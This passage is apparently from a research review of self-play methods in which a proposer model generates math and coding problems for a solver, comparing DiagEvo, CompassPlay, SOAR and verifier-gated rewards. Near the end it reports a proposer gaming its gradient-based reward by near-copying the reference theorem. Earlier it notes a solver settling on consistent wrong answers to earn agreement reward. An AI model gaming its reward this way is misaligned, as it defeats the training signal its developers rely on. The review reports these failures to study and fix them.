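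Giving the proposer correct information about the solver's failures made training worse in one case. When the solver was rewarded for agreement, training without the gate collapsed sooner if the proposer's reward used the solver's true failure rate than if it relied on the outputs the proposer claimed. The researchers think cleaner problems made it easier for the solver to settle on a shared wrong answer. So even accurate information about where the solver fails can't correct those failures if the solver then learns from unreliable answers.

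### Hard problems that pass a validity check

Lai, Feng and colleagues (May 2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, made the proposer's reward depend on validity. Their proposer writes a problem together with its answer, and a verifier accepts or rejects the pair. With a solve rate of s, the reward is

1 − s if the verifier accepts the pair, and 0 if it does not.

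The cleanest test uses indefinite integrals, because the proposer can work backward from the answer. For example, it can differentiate (x − arctan x)/(1 + x²) and ask the solver to integrate the result, (2x·arctan x − x²)/(1 + x²)². The proposer has the easier task because differentiation follows fixed rules, while integration often depends on finding the right method. Similarly, multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product. A program verifies the solver's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the problem.

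Unlike the rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero, this reward is highest for a valid problem that the solver gets wrong every time. Such problems made up 4.6% of the proposer's output in the first iteration and 8.7% in the third. The solver doesn't train on them immediately, because its training set includes only problems it solves 10% to 90% of the time, but they stay in an archive and can enter the training set once the solver begins to solve them. An independent answer key lets the program find consistent mistakes that a vote would miss.

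The proposer learned to write valid problems before it learned to write hard ones. In the first 50 training steps, the valid share rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the solver's success rate on valid problems rose slightly from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, the valid share was 75.5% and the solver's success rate had fallen to 17.6%. Without the validity check, a reward of 1 − s would have been highest for the invalid pairs that made up most of the initial output, because a correct solver rarely matches a wrong answer key.

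After three iterations, the solver, Qwen3-4B-Base, had improved from 28.8% to 51.0% accuracy on competition integrals. R-Zero reached at most 31.9%, and reinforcement learning without self-play reached 38.8%. The advantage was smaller in general mathematics, where language models acted as verifiers. Lai and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69.0% for their system, 66.2% for R-Zero's best iteration and 67.6% without self-play. They compare complete systems, and their system also starts from human-written problems and a larger model's demonstrations, so the validity check may explain only part of the difference.

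Lai and colleagues found that new integrals their solver had failed in all ten attempts were also challenging for other Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The valid integrals also grew longer, from an average of 24 operations, variables and constants in the first iteration to 44 in the third. Checking validity removed problems that seemed hard only because they were invalid, but much of the remaining difficulty was shared by other models, and some of it probably came from length.

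### Aiming at recorded mistakes

A solver's failed attempts contain its specific mistakes, which a solve rate doesn't record. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) introduced DiagEvo, a system that extracts causes of error from failed attempts and passes them to the proposer. A separate language model, the diagnostician, reads the attempts. It is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 by default, and its weights never change.

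In one case, the solver twice attempted to find x from log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 and reached x = 3 ± 2√3 both times. In one attempt, it then checked that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller value, and its answer matched the pseudo-label. It skipped this check in the other attempt. The diagnostician looks for the earliest point where two such attempts diverge and describes the cause in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the numbers in the problem. Here, the cause was failing to check solutions against the original restrictions on x.

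DiagEvo stores the causes in a memory, counts how often each one recurs, and groups related causes under a skill. In the next round, some of the proposer's prompts name a cause and ask for a problem that the solver can answer only by overcoming it. More frequent causes appear in more prompts. The remaining prompts ask for any challenging problem, and their share is

ε = 1 / (1 + z/k),

where z is the number of failures recorded under active causes, divided by the number in round one, and k is 0.5. If the number of failures is the same as in round one, then z is 1 and a third of the prompts are free of any target.

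DiagEvo marks a cause as mastered when the solver's attempts at problems aimed at it reach an average agreement of 70%. It then stops targeting that cause alone, but may pair it with a still active cause from the same skill and ask for a problem that involves both. In the logarithm case, the proposer later wrote a problem that involved checking both the restrictions on x and whether a lower bound can be reached.

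On Qwen3-8B-Base, DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, 4.5 points above R-Zero. Wei and colleagues also tested DiagEvo with parts removed, which allows a rough breakdown of the gain.

| Version | Mathematics average | Difference from row above |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 67.8% | |
| DiagEvo without targeting | 69.5% | +1.7 |
| Targeting, but no cause ever counts as mastered | 70.1% | +0.6 |
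| Causes can count as mastered, but no pairing | 70.8% | +0.7 |
| Full DiagEvo | 72.3% | +1.5 |

Targeting and the features built on it account for 2.8 of the 4.5 points. The other 1.7 points remain without any targeting, probably in part because DiagEvo drops questions whose two most common answers have similar numbers of votes. Naming causes of error in the prompts adds only 0.6 points before mastery and pairing are added. Differences this small could be noise, and the breakdown might change if the parts were added in another order. Aiming every problem at a recorded cause averaged 70.1%, worse than mixing in untargeted ones.

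Some of the 2.8 points may come from more varied problems rather than a better match to the solver's weaknesses. Wei and colleagues did not run a useful control, which would be to give the proposer causes that the diagnostician had found in a different solver's failures. If those causes worked just as well, the gain would come from having specific instructions, whichever solver they described.

The memory did reduce the role of length. Without it, the average question grew from 45.6 to 168.9 words, but with it the average stayed near 73 words after round two. Later questions were harder for a fixed copy of Qwen3-8B-Base in both versions, so the proposer with the memory made problems harder without making them longer.

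DiagEvo counts an attempt as failed if it disagrees with the majority-vote pseudo-label, so when the majority is wrong, the diagnostician may record a correct step as a mistake. On 200 round-five questions with human-checked answers, DiagEvo's pseudo-labels were right 75% of the time, compared with 65% without the memory and the stricter filter. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a cause of failure can also count as mastered because the solver now gives the same wrong answer consistently.

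### Did the proposer lack this information?

DiagEvo's gain doesn't show whether the proposer lacked information about the solver's mistakes or had it but didn't use it. R-Zero's proposer never sees the solver's attempts and learns about the solver only through its reward. Its prompt asks only for a challenging question. Even if the proposer's network encoded which checks the solver tends to skip, this prompt might not lead the proposer to use that information.

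Some of the recorded causes are also easy to guess. Any mathematics teacher knows that students forget to check their solutions to logarithmic equations, and a language model could predict the same of a solver. Naming the cause may only point the proposer to general knowledge it already had.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the proposer to list the solver's likely mistakes before any diagnosis, then using that list as the memory. If the list worked as well as the diagnosed causes, the proposer had useful information that the usual prompt failed to draw out. If it worked worse, the proposer either lacked the information or could not state it. The list would show privileged knowledge only if it also worked better than one from another model of similar ability. The generic explanations that Ezra and colleagues collected, such as a model confusing Paris with Berlin, suggest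 that the proposer's list might not be very good.

Wei and colleagues did not have the solver diagnose its own failures. Their three diagnosticians, with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, were all separate models. The closest case to self-diagnosis paired the smallest diagnostician with a Qwen3 solver of the same size. If similarity helped the diagnostician identify the solver's failures, replacing it with the largest one should help this solver less than the others. The replacement added 1.0 point for both the 4-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solvers, and 1.2 points for OctoThinker-8B, a solver from the Llama family. These differences are too small to show whether similarity helps. In the earlier experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, GPT-4 did find patterns in its own failures, but only after it had a list of questions it had got wrong.

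An outside model can also write problems from failed attempts without naming a cause. In *Socratic-Zero* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), a teacher with 235 billion parameters reads the solver's failed solution and revises the problem. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 solver trained this way averaged 56.1% on seven mathematics benchmarks. An earlier method that also generates problems from failures reached 40.9%, barely more than the 40.7% from a fixed set of extra problems. Generating problems from failures was therefore not enough to produce the large gain. The *Socratic-Zero* teacher also grades the attempts and supplies correct solutions, and the solver learns from them by a different training method. Any of these differences could explain much of the improvement.

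### Rewarding progress on outside problems

R-Zero and DiagEvo infer the solver's weaknesses from problems the proposer wrote. *CompassPlay*, from September 2026, adds problems from an outside source. In its coding experiments, the proposer and solver share the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The reward estimates whether training on a proposed coding problem would also help the solver with 32 reference problems from the MATH training set. The proposer never sees the reference problems.

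The estimate relies on gradients. For a problem with a known solution, the solver's loss measures how improbable the solver finds that solution. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Let g be the gradient for a proposed problem and g_ref the average gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem lowers the average loss on the reference problems by approximately

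η (g · g_ref).

So the step helps when the two gradients point in similar directions. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

(g · g_ref) / (|g| |g_ref|).

Dividing by the lengths matters because a large gradient can have a large dot product even if most of it points in other directions. With two weights and g_ref = (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) has a dot product of 3, while one with gradient (1, 0) has a dot product of 1. Their cosines are 0.6 and 1, so the cosine favors the second problem, whose gradient points exactly in the reference direction. With one run of each version, rewarding the cosine gave accuracy 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics than rewarding the dot product.

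The table compares the cosine reward with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward and with a proposer that received no reward. It shows the mean and standard deviation where there were three runs.

| Proposer's reward | Runs | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | – | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| None | 1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty (Absolute Zero) | 3 | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| Cosine (CompassPlay) | 3 | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

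CompassPlay's 2.7-point gain over the difficulty reward in mathematics is uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.8 points if the runs are treated as independent. CompassPlay also used about a third more computing time. When both methods had used about 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

Rewarding the proposer for difficulty did not improve mathematics scores compared with giving it no reward. The unrewarded setup led by 0.3 points, but it was run only once, so the lead means very little. Most of the improvement in both subjects clearly occurred without a reward for difficulty, though the unrewarded proposer still changed along with the solver.

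Like the rewards based on solve rates, the cosine reward doesn't require the proposer to know anything about the solver. It also gives the proposer no reward for problems that the solver failed in every attempt, as in Absolute Zero.

A proposer can exploit rewards based on gradients too. In the theorem-proving experiments, the reference was the solver's proof of a theorem shown in the proposer's prompt. The proposer learned to copy that theorem, often changing only the names. By iteration 75, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty reduced that share to below 0.5%.

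### Measuring weaknesses on other problems

All of these studies test their solvers on outside benchmarks, but a higher average doesn't mean that the proposer found the solver's weaknesses.

Of the proposer rewards these studies introduce, only CompassPlay's coding reward uses human-written problems to judge whether a new problem is useful. But its 32 reference problems were not chosen because the solver failed them, so they represent a desired skill rather than a measured weakness. For comparison, *CompassPlay* also reimplements SOAR, an earlier method that does use measured weaknesses. SOAR trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed problems, then rewards the proposer for the copy's improvement on a reference set. In this version, the reference set came from about 370 MATH problems that the original model had failed in all 32 attempts.

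The SOAR run ended at 33.2% in mathematics, down from 40.5% before training. This is weak evidence against the idea, because it was a single run of 20 steps and differed from the original method in five ways. Bailey and colleagues also used independently measured failures, showing their proposer theorems that the solver had not proved from a fixed set, but those failures were individual problems rather than failure modes.

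None of these studies sorted the solver's benchmark failures by type and compared them with the problems its proposer wrote. Lai and colleagues had a language model label 249 generated integrals by the main technique each requires, but they did not report which techniques the solver struggled with on human-written integrals. If the two distributions of techniques matched, the proposer would have found the solver's weak techniques without being given a list of them.

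DiagEvo's memory would also allow such a comparison. By round five, it contained 244 causes of failure under about 36 skills. Researchers could run the same diagnostician on the solver's failures from a benchmark with reliable answers, then count how many have a cause in the memory. They would need the same count for a different solver, because solvers of similar size probably share many causes. If the memory covered both solvers' failures equally well, DiagEvo would mostly have recorded difficulties that both solvers share.
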